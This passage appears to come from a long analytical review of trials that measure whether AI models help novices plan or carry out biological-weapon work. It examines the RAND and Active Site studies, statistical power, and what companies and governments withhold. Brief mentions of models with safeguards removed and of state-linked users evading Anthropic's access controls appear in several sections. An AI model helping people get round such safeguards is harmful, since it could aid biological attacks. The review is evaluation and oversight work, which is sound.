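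To support the third explanation, they cited a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon. (That is about 0.02%; the report gives 0.0001%.) The rarity of past biological attacks suggests that the task is hard, but almost all of them happened before language models were available, so their rarity is not evidence about whether the models make the task easier.

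The report states that attack planning is beyond the capability of the models of summer 2023, but it also cautions that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". According to Walsh, whose critique appeared two months later, RAND's press release went further and claimed that language models add nothing to the danger of a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state groups. An interval from −1.2 to +0.8 is too wide to support that claim.

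Walsh also objected that RAND did not name the models, so nobody could compare its result with results for other models or study which features of a model mattered. Another of Walsh's objections was that a single score for each plan did not show why the plan failed. Two plans might both score 3, one because of a mistake that a slightly better model would have caught and the other because of an obstacle that no advice could remove. That difference matters more than the average score to someone trying to predict what the next model will change.

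He also pointed out that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. This is a stronger objection to OpenAI's trial, in which people with GPT-4 did better on average, than to RAND's, in which teams with the models did worse. A larger RAND trial with the same difference would have shown that the models made the plans worse. But RAND's twelve teams were too few to establish whether the models made the plans better or worse.

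### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues, who ran their trial for the non-profit Active Site between June and August 2025, avoided several of these problems. They named the models and tested people doing laboratory work. They used versions without safety classifiers, the filters companies add to block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the result. All 153 novices had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

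The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants did, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The risk ratio, the AI group's success rate divided by the internet-only group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

How reassuring that interval is depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. As a difference, it runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a gain of 21.6 points, and the results rule out a gain anywhere near that size. But the assumed gain was also slightly more than a doubling, and the ratio interval does not exclude a doubling. The trial therefore offers real reassurance about how many extra novices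 out of a hundred would have succeeded with mid-2025 models, but much less about whether those models doubled a low success rate.

The trial lost most of its power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had chosen the group sizes to give a 90% chance of detecting the effect they planned for. They calculated afterwards that, with only 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeding, they had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean about 12% of the AI group succeeding. They had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean about 17% succeeding. A trial like this would therefore miss a near doubling of the success rate almost two times in three.

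With only nine successes in total, chance also strongly affects the estimate. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and headlines might have described a slight benefit.

All-or-nothing outcomes are prone to this problem. Active Site had a good reason to choose one, since someone who fails any core task has not made a virus. But an all-or-nothing outcome doesn't measure partial progress, where a model's help may show up sooner. Walsh described a similar feature in OpenAI's trial, where a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones.

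The results for individual tasks are more informative. The percentages below are from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, and the ratios are from the paper.

| Task | AI group | Internet-only group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
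| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but some are less reassuring than others. For measuring RNA, the data are consistent with a more than fourfold gain. The interval for pipetting looks much narrower, mostly because 78% of the internet-only group succeeded, which leaves little room for the ratio to rise. Its upper end is a gain of 16.9 percentage points, which would mean that about 95% of people with AI succeeded.

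The AI group's advantage was clearest in growing cells, where its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (*p* = 0.025). But excluding people with poor attendance weakens the protection that random assignment gives, because the model might have influenced who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each reflects a different skill. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used, a *p*-value of 0.025 across four tasks would not be significant. Conversely, Walsh reports that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the correction. Whether a study is counted as a null result can therefore depend on whether it corrects for multiple tests, a choice on which competent statisticians disagree.

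Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and found that more people completed the step in the AI group than in the control group for 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same people appear at every step, and a group that starts a task in larger numbers will tend to stay ahead at the later steps. The count is better evidence that the models helped people start the tasks than that they helped people finish them.

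### From 0.79 to 1.4

After seeing how few people had finished, the team fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. The model treats the tasks as related, so the estimate for a task with few successes moves towards the pattern in the others. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 (if the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that this range contains the true value). For a "typical" task of this kind, including ones the participants had not attempted, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

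The estimate of about 1.4 is probably a better guess than 0.79 because it uses far more of the data, but it also depends on more assumptions. The team chose the method after the results were in. If AI helps with growing cells but not with assembling DNA, combining the two will overstate how much AI helps with the harder task. The tasks also weren't independent, since participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus.

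Active Site concludes with "some confidence" that the models had no large effect. This is fair if "large" means more than about a 2.5-fold effect, but all of these intervals include a doubling, which a security official might well consider large.

They are also close to the results of the study by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared the same month and is usually cited as evidence for the opposite view. At the low end of that study's interval, a novice who would get 5% of the questions right unaided becomes about 2.4 times as accurate with AI, which is inside Active Site's interval for the core tasks. The two studies measured different skills, but with ranges this close, a "significant" result in one and a "not significant" result in the other don't mean that either study is wrong.

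### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Models that beat experts on biology tests gave novices little help in the trial's laboratory work. Many readers took this as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects society from untrained people with chatbots. Evidence from the participants partly supports this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and videos show the handling that written instructions leave out. People in the AI group also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them.

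In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, the only one of the five in which the AI group had done worse. Before doing any bench work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set the trial supplied and the right method for joining them. Models ought to be good at this part because it requires no manual skill.

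In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as though most people had known what to do and then failed at the lab work.

The notebooks contradicted this. Many participants had asked for several pieces, and the original analysis had counted them as correct if the right ones were among them. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces and four had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method, which left only 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than the 12 out of 56 (21%) that the original coding implied.

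They traced much of the failure to the models, which had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed such errors too, but the recount shows how much they could have mattered. If good advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, because the 29 who chose correctly were probably more capable or more careful than the others, which might also have helped them at the bench.

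The recount covers only people who had AI, so it explains the trial's result but does not replace it. Revising the estimate of uplift would require applying the same standard to the internet-only group. Its members also had to choose the right pieces, and 18% of them completed the task.

The finding matters most for judging how long the null result will stay useful. A better model could change the outcome if novices failed because the advice was wrong, but it would not help much if they failed because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift, but they examined only the quality of the models' advice, not whether it helped novices in a laboratory.

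SecureBio already had a position on this question. Nine days earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Mak co-wrote both pieces. But the counts from the notebooks do not depend on that argument, and other researchers with access to the notebooks could repeat them.

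In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors called the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and noted that four new frontier models had come out while the trial was running. He suggested that such trials might underestimate what models can do in the real world, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have checked it for mistakes. But participants who uploaded more pictures or used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so it is not clear that more practice would have changed the result.

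Other features of the design probably made the work easier than a real project would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. They could attempt several of the tasks separately, without using the product of one in the next. But they could not ask another person for help or study after hours, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The METR author's post on his lessons leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, and these conditions do not settle the question.

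### A checklist for null results

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating AI safety tests like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. For a null result on AI and biological weapons, readers can mostly answer both questions from six details.

1. Model date. Find out when the models came out, not when the paper did. Active Site's paper appeared about six months after its last session, and RAND's about six months after the summer whose models it tested.
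2. Safeguards. Check whether the models could refuse to answer. If they could, the result may not apply to someone who can remove the safeguards.
3. Participants. Novices may fail to notice bad advice that a trained biologist would reject. A null result for one group is weak evidence about the other.
4. Task. Written plans leave out manual skill, while a laboratory trial may leave out planning and obtaining materials. If almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds, the task can hide a real difference.
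5. Power. Look for the chance of detecting an effect that would matter, calculated from the success rate that the researchers observed, not the one they had hoped for.
6. Largest effect not excluded. Read the upper end of the interval both as a ratio and in percentage points. If a paper gives only counts, they still set a limit: when nobody in a group of ten succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about one in four.

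## Finding out what was withheld and who decided

Readers can't learn about unpublished trials from the published ones, however closely they read. A team that finishes an uplift study can withhold its existence, the direction of its result, the size of the effect, or its methods and materials. Only withholding the first three can skew a reader's count of the results.

Hiding a study's existence does the most damage, because readers don't know that anything is missing. If the team discloses the study but not its result, readers at least know how many results are missing. Of the thirteen public trials that included a group working without AI, seven are reassuring and four are alarming. One more trial with an unknown result could make that eight to four or seven to five, but reassuring trials would still outnumber alarming ones.

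A team can also announce the direction of its result but not the size of the effect. Anyone counting studies by direction can still include that study, but anyone averaging the published effects has to omit it. If teams with alarming results tend to give only the direction, while teams with reassuring results publish all their numbers, the average will be too low even though no study is missing from the count.

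Withholding the methods and materials does not change the count or the average, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the work or finding mistakes, which could have pushed the result either way. Most of what would directly help an attacker is in this fourth category, so researchers can be very cautious without skewing the record.

### RAND announced its trial before publishing the outcome

RAND told the public about its trial three months before it published the result. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces RAND's web page for a first report, dated 16 October 2023. The report gave preliminary findings that the models had produced concerning text, including guidance useful for planning an attack, but left the practical effect to future research. The next day RAND publicised the work in a newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). RAND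 published the comparison between teams, which had a null result, in January 2024.

RAND therefore published the worrying examples first and the reassuring comparison second, the opposite of what someone trying to hide bad news would do. It isn't clear whether RAND knew the outcome in October. The January report includes excerpts from chats dated between 16 August and 22 September 2023, so the teams were working well before the announcement, but it doesn't say when the experts met to score the plans. Either way, people would have noticed if RAND had announced the study and then never published a result.

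Mouton and colleagues published the plans' scores but not the plans. They left out the models' names, and they rewrote the prompts in their excerpts so that readers could not see how the teams had got the answers. They printed parts of some of the most troubling answers but stressed that these generally matched what anyone could already find online.

RAND could use that defence to show more of its evidence because its finding was reassuring. If a model had given a team information that the team could not have found online, the same reasoning would have counted against printing the excerpt. In this case the difference affected only the materials and left the headline result unchanged.

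RAND's own managers gave the final approval, and few outsiders had an obvious power to stop publication. The researchers used no classified information and needed no security clearances. RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own income, so no client could object. AI companies gave the researchers secure access to the models, but Mouton and colleagues do not say whether those companies saw the findings before release.

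In the January report, RAND did not specifically promise to publish this trial whatever the result. It did restate its general commitment to publishing its research findings openly, which applies to alarming results as much as to reassuring ones. RAND has since published Brent and McKelvey's alarming assessment, but that was not an uplift trial, so it does not show how RAND would have treated an uplift trial with alarming results.

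### Active Site's board could have refused

Active Site had an advisory board of ten people decide whether to publish. According to Hong and colleagues, the board advised on the trial's design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and "authorized publication". If its authorisation was more than a formality, the board could have refused.

Two of the trial's three funders each had a representative on the ten-member board involved in decisions about publication. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that made the models in the trial. The other was Sentinel Bio, which also funds biosecurity work. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but they don't say the same about publication.

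There is some evidence that the trial's backers were prepared for an alarming result. The team planned for the AI group to succeed about twice as often as the internet-only group. In a companion study, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet-only group. An organisation with those expectations would have had little reason to pay for a large trial if it wanted only reassurance. But Hong and colleagues mention no promise to publish an alarming result.

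They did *pre-register* the trial, recording its design and planned analysis before the results were known. They registered the design before the participants started, and the detailed analysis plan before the analysts learned who had been in which group. This makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. If the registration is public, it also lets outsiders notice if the results are never published, but pre-registration doesn't oblige anyone to publish them.

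Active Site was more open about its methods than RAND. It named the models, gave the pass mark for each task, and published its analysis plan and code. But its data availability statement does not cover the participants' chat transcripts or laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez and colleagues needed those records for their recount of the DNA task, so nobody could have done it from the paper alone.

The existence of this trial would have been very hard to hide. Active Site recruited participants through advertisements at universities and on social media, and an ethics board approved the protocol. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the design or operations. A company that tests ten people on its own premises need not leave such evidence. Small trials inside companies are therefore the easiest to hide, and they are also the kind that Anthropic has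 published most often.

### What companies report about their own tests

When an AI company tests its own model, it usually decides how much to report. In June 2025 Epoch AI compared what eight developers had published and found large differences. Anthropic had reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI had reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's account of Llama 4 were even less comprehensive.

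As Epoch AI pointed out, companies also leave out facts that would hardly help an attacker, such as who did the testing and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Missing details are therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding an alarming result.

Outside testers fill only some of the gaps. Epoch AI cites a UK government institute's tests of five models in May 2024 and RAND analyses covering more than 30 models, but in two of these cases the testers did not name the models. Readers can count a result for an unnamed model, but they can't tell whether a newer model has made the result obsolete.

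In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. It gave no figure, task or comparison group to support this. The same announcement said that Anthropic would relax filters that had blocked almost all biology questions when the model came out.

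The announcement is good evidence that a company will sometimes disclose that results about a product it sells point in an alarming direction. But it adds nothing to an estimate of the average effect. Counting it as a new study could also be misleading, because Anthropic did not say which assessments it meant, and they may overlap with the exercises in its June 2026 system card, which the count of published studies already includes.

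Anthropic has also withheld a whole appendix from one of its risk reports. The table of contents lists it only as redacted, which at least lets readers know that something was removed. The appendix sits between one on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Nothing indicates that it concerns biology, so there is no basis for counting it as a missing uplift study.

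### Meta's missing result and other gaps

Meta's Llama 4 trial is the clearest known gap. Meta released the model in April 2025 and mentions an uplift trial in its documentation, but gives no results. The trial might have found substantial uplift, but it might equally have produced a null result that nobody thought worth writing up, or been too small to show anything.

Epoch AI also mentions an uplift trial for Meta's earlier model, Llama 3, that is not in the count of thirteen. A study can be missing from a list because the compiler overlooked it rather than because a company concealed it. It makes sense to rule out an oversight before concluding that a study was suppressed.

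As of June 2025, Epoch AI found no information about whether four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risks. Any of them may have published something since. Unlike Meta, which acknowledged a trial but gave no result, these developers may have no results to report.

Companies have also mentioned studies whose results might still be published. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had funded longer-term studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect biological risk. Anthropic did not name the studies, but Active Site's trial may be one of them, since Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says leading companies were reportedly investing in laboratory uplift trials. Readers can follow up on these announcements by asking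 what happened to the studies.

### Results that only governments see

On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies deploying the most advanced AI systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons. Companies had to report their findings to the federal government but did not have to make them public, as Mouton and colleagues noted at the time. President Trump later rescinded the order, and there appears to be no public account of what the companies reported under it.

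Companies had to report test results whether they were alarming or reassuring, so these reports should not be assumed to contain mostly alarming ones. Confidentiality alone would have made the public record smaller without biasing it. The record would be biased if a company reported everything to the government but put only the reassuring results in its system card, and outsiders cannot check whether this happened. Many of the reports may also have described tests of models without human participants, in which case publishing them all would add few uplift studies.

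Companies may now have more choice about what they tell officials. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a September Axios article, describes the current American system as voluntary consultations between AI companies and the federal government. Under such a system, a company can choose which results to share with officials as well as which to publish, so even officials may not have them all.

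Governments withhold information from companies too. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote: "Partly because of information access restrictions, we have a limited understanding" of who the attackers might be and which capabilities matter to them. It was also unsure how to translate those capabilities into real-world risk. Transformer, which quotes the system card, attributes the restrictions to national security agencies.

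Anthropic lacks information about attackers; it was not saying that somebody had hidden an uplift study from it. Without that information, Anthropic cannot be sure how much its own scores matter, even though it has published more uplift trials than any other company. An official who knew what a particular group lacked might find the same score much more or much less alarming than Anthropic does.

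### Anthropic's misuse cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is an example of announcing a worrying finding while removing details. It includes five cases in which people used the company's models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no other company had published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

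Anthropic said it was withholding the names of the institutions and countries, as well as the specific biological agents and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it was not claiming they intended harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could put them in danger. However, some of the case descriptions still name the viruses. In at least the first case, Anthropic also shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

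The cases show that scientists, some with state support, were using the models for research that could serve either medicine or weapons, but they don't show how much the models helped. In one case, a model drafted a complete grant application for sensitive virus research in about an hour, but Anthropic does not say how long the applicants would have needed without it. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models. The number of messages indicates how much the researcher used Claude, but it doesn't measure uplift.

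In the passage that Bettelheim and Owens quote, Anthropic took these cases as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant research of this kind and routinely evade the company's access controls. It said the cases were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

The cases also cannot show how common such use is, because Anthropic selected its most notable and novel examples and said they were not typical of misuse. None of the biological cases involved its strongest models. The cases should therefore not be counted as uplift studies, even though they point in an alarming direction.

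A company that learns something alarming can publish part of it, which weakens one argument for silence, that the only choice is between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Anthropic told the public roughly what had happened and gave authorities more detail. A team with an alarming trial could likewise publish its headline result and give authorities more.

### No confirmed case of suppression

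No one is confirmed to have completed an uplift study, found substantial uplift and suppressed the direction of the result. The table shows what is public at each of the four levels for the main decisions on record.

| Case | Existence | Direction | Size | Methods and materials | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial | Public before the result | Public | Public | Plans, prompts and model names withheld | RAND |
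| Active Site's trial | Public | Public | Public | Mostly public; transcripts and notebooks not included | Advisory board, including two funders |
| Anthropic's system-card trials | Public | Public | Often public, but hard to interpret | Marking schemes and other details withheld | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 assessments | Public | Public | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Anthropic |
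| Meta's Llama 4 trial | Public | Not published | Not published | Not published | Meta |
| Reports under the 2023 order | Reporting duty public; individual reports not | Not public | Not public | Not public | Companies and the US government |

Meta's trial is the only identifiable uplift study in the table with no published finding on whether AI helped, and nobody outside Meta knows whether its result was alarming. The reports to the US government might contain other such studies. For everything else in the table, the public knows whether AI was found to help, and the omissions mainly make the results harder to check or compare.

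The absence of a confirmed case does not mean that nobody has suppressed a result. The table can include only studies that somebody disclosed, so it would show no confirmed case even if a few companies had successfully hidden small trials.

Public registrations and grant records could still reveal unpublished studies worth asking about, such as a trial with no paper several years after registration or a funded uplift study that never reported results. These records wouldn't show whether AI had helped participants. Confirming suppression would require both the result and a record of the decision to withhold it, such as a review board's minutes or a research team member's account.

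## Other pressures on what gets published

Caution about information hazards would make the public record too reassuring, but other pressures also affect what gets published. Readers like surprising findings, some funders want governments to take the risk more seriously, and AI companies can gain from either alarming or reassuring results. In addition, by the time a slow trial is published, better models have replaced the ones it tested. Because some of these pressures favour alarming results, readers can tell which way the record is biased overall only by examining the studies themselves.

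### Surprising findings

In fields with ordinary publication bias, journals accept positive findings more readily, partly because they make better stories. The same preference would make alarming uplift studies easier to publish, counteracting caution about publishing them. But journal editors have had little influence on this literature, because most of the thirteen trials with a group working without AI came out in system cards, company posts, think-tank reports or preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

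A null result can also be the surprising one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that Active Site's trial would find more than twice as many successes with AI as without it. In his post for METR, one of the trial's senior authors writes that the result surprised most of them, and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. Transformer and *From Protocol to Pipette* both discussed the trial within a month, so the null result was not ignored as uninteresting.

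The preference for striking findings probably affects what people repeat more than what researchers publish. The 2023 MIT classroom exercise had no group using a search engine, yet several policy papers cited it as evidence that language models would make biological weapons easier to develop. Jia and colleagues write that press coverage in 2026 revived the debate about whether AI can help non-experts. A prominent *New York Times* article that April drew on transcripts of chatbots' answers, which can't show what a search engine would have found. People who follow the subject through newspapers and policy papers will probably get a more alarming picture than those who read the thirteen trials.

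### Funders, advocates and "Propaganda or Science"

A funder who already believes that AI makes biological attacks more likely may choose researchers who agree, or prefer studies designed to demonstrate the danger. This can make the record too alarming even if nobody falsifies anything. The same organisations often do both research and advocacy. SecureBio, some of whose staff worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, has sent recommendations on AI policy to NIST, the American standards agency. Its first recommendation was that NIST's guidance on AI risk should discuss biosecurity.

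The most detailed accusation of this kind came in "Propaganda or Science", a pseudonymous 2023 essay. It examined a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The essay followed up every citation in the paper that concerned biological weapons, checking whether the evidence showed that models provide information people could not easily get elsewhere, and whether it showed that a lack of such information is what stops people from making weapons.

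None of the citations passed. The best evidence came from Anthropic, which reported in 2023 that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work slightly compared with the internet alone, and that this effect was likely to grow. It did not give a figure for the effect or say whether the experts had spent comparable time searching online. The essay accepted this as some evidence, but objected to basing laws on a company's interpretation of data that outsiders could not see.

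Most of the other citations led back to the MIT exercise or to papers that had described the risk as speculative. The essay's best argument was that an experiment with no internet-only group cannot show that a model adds nothing, so it provides little evidence that the model helps.

The essay's author also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the effective altruism movement, had funded much of the work in question. Its grants included about $1.4 million to SecureBio and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The author suggested that Open Philanthropy might have paid for honest research that happened to lack proper controls, or might have wanted respectable citations for a policy it already favoured, and suspected that the truth lay somewhere in between.

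Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio and disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded him, agreed that none of the papers showed that the models of the time increased the risk. He said he would welcome a version of SecureBio's latest study with a control group. But he thought the essay had overlooked information hazards. He said biosecurity researchers often base their views partly on evidence they think is too dangerous to share. He conceded that this makes it hard to catch errors, such as a researcher misreading a secret example.

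The essay's author replied that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret information should be above reproach in everything it does make public. He or she said it should make its public reasoning easy to test and pay trusted critics to work with it. Kaufman answered that security laws are often based on secret information, and that only one step of the policy argument, the claim that models without safeguards would soon pass the essay's two tests, depended on hazardous information. He said researchers could make progress on that question in public with more thorough evaluations.

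One of the researchers behind the latest SecureBio study also replied. In that study, people with some training in biology had questioned an open model whose safeguards the team had removed. The researcher accepted that a comparison with internet search would have made the work more rigorous, and that it did not show that current models significantly increased the risk. The team's main concern was with future models, which could act as cheap tutors as well as sources of facts. (This study brings the number of public studies with human participants to at least nineteen, but it leaves the thirteen controlled trials unchanged.)

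Others disputed the claim about funding. An employee of another organisation that Open Philanthropy supported could recall only one project that the funder had proposed. That is only partly reassuring, because a funder can also shape a field by choosing whom to support. A better rebuttal was that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research, which the essay had not mentioned, arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk.

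In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant pointed out that RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already writing up a comparison between teams with and without models. RAND published that trial in January 2024, with a null result. Another participant objected to the essay's first test, arguing that small inconveniences put people off, so a model could add to the danger even if all the information it provided was available online. Uplift trials can detect some of this effect, because a model that saves time should help people working to a deadline.

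The essay accused Open Philanthropy of funding research that would give the same answer whatever the truth was. The later record does not support this as a description of the field. Esvelt, whose MIT group is affiliated with SecureBio, later published a controlled trial with a null result. Active Site did too, with money from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The Centre for the Governance of AI, whose paper the essay attacked, now lists the trial by Hong and colleagues on its website.

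The same trial is also a modest test of Kaufman's defence. If private evidence had accurately shown experts how much models could help novices, they should have predicted the result well. The forecasters' predicted gain of 15 percentage points is far outside the trial's 95% interval, but their predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside it. They were clearly wrong about how many people would finish, but may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. It is also unclear how many of them had seen any private evidence.

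### Companies can gain from either result

A company about to release a model has good reason to want a reassuring result, because an alarming one may force it to delay the release or add filters that annoy customers. Epoch AI argues that this gives companies an incentive to underreport biological risks or to test for them too little. If a company tests too little to get an alarming result, there is no suppressed study for anyone to find.

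There are also incentives in the other direction, because a model that helps people in the laboratory is a better product for scientists. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting experimental data, and reported how much GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards understanding disease and developing treatments. But a novice attacker would also need help interpreting failed experiments, so a safety team could have reported similar gains as a warning.

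Alarming disclosures can also strengthen the case for regulation. After Anthropic published its misuse cases in September 2026, Gounder (2026) argued in *Anthropic report* that they revealed gaps in American rules, because no law had required Anthropic to intervene. A company that sells access to closed models might benefit commercially if governments restricted open ones. None of this shows why Anthropic published the cases, and doing so also exposed it to criticism of its safeguards.

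According to Transformer, AI companies changed their tone on biological risk within a year. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. The change in tone isn't good evidence of motive, because a company might say this either to advertise its model's power or because it had honestly measured a more capable model.

### Old models and late results

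Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, the trial's senior author writes in a post for METR. Money was a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives as the cost of one well-known set of biology questions. He thinks the main shortage is people who can run such trials well.

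Null results go out of date faster than alarming ones, so publication delays affect them more. If a model from 2025 helped novices, a better model from 2026 will probably help them at least as much, unless its developer has added safeguards, but the newer model might help even if the older one did not. A reader who treats both kinds of result as descriptions of current models will therefore be too reassured. Active Site tested models that are now about eighteen months old, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered its participants.

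A late result does more damage if people can download the model, because the company can't recall copies that have already been downloaded. The METR post points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a trial later finds a problem.

### A review limited to public evidence

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, first posted in December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) asked whether the publicly available evidence justified concern about AI and biological weapons. Four of the review's thirteen authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and the others came from universities and a research institute. The essay's question about funders' interests also applies to this review, although these companies would benefit from findings that the risk is low.

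The review concluded that the public studies were immature, often speculative and short of detail, and did not support popular fears. It also concluded that current language models and specialised biological design tools "do not pose an immediate risk". Readers can easily confuse the two conclusions. A review of public studies can support the first, which is a judgement about the literature, whatever companies have kept private. The second is a claim about the world, and it would follow only if the public trials could have detected a worrying effect and nothing important was missing from them.

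The review's table listed four studies on language models, three of which compared people using AI with people using the internet. According to its caption, all three found "a non-significant increase in risk". But in RAND's study, teams with models scored slightly lower on average than those without, although the teams using one of the two models scored slightly higher. For Anthropic's trial of Claude 3, the table itself listed "minor uplift" of unclear statistical significance. The count of seven reassuring trials includes the Claude 3 trial as showing no significant difference. Moving it to the unclear group, in line with the review's table, would leave six reassuring, four alarming and three unclear.

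Peppin and colleagues also noticed that most of these studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte later bought. A flaw in how Gryphon designed tasks or scored answers could have affected all three controlled trials, so their similar results are weaker evidence than similar results from three independent teams would be.

The review's main conclusion stayed the same in its second version, although the evidence it cited from AI companies changed. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's judgement that its o1-preview and o1-mini models posed "limited risk" and did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. The 2025 version replaced this with OpenAI's statement that a newer system met its threshold for medium risk, and added Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beginning to match or exceed human performance on several biology tests. The sentence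 about immediate risk and the list of four studies did not change. The list left out Anthropic's small trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Esvelt's null result, both of which were public by March 2025.

Peppin and colleagues opened their conclusion with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That rule is sensible if researchers are free to publish their evidence. If those with the most alarming evidence can release only a summary, the public literature will fail the test whether or not the danger is real, so failing it is only weak evidence of safety. Peppin and colleagues assessed what the public evidence supported and did not adjust for findings that might be missing, although they warned that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

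Peppin and colleagues do not appear to have revised their assessment since the trials of 2026, which made part of it out of date. The review said the existing evidence suggested no statistically significant uplift, but Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic have since reported significant gains on written tasks. The review also doubted whether information leads to success in the laboratory, and Active Site's trial is consistent with that doubt, since it found no significant gain there. At least one critic has cited the review to show how fast the picture changed, noting that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025.

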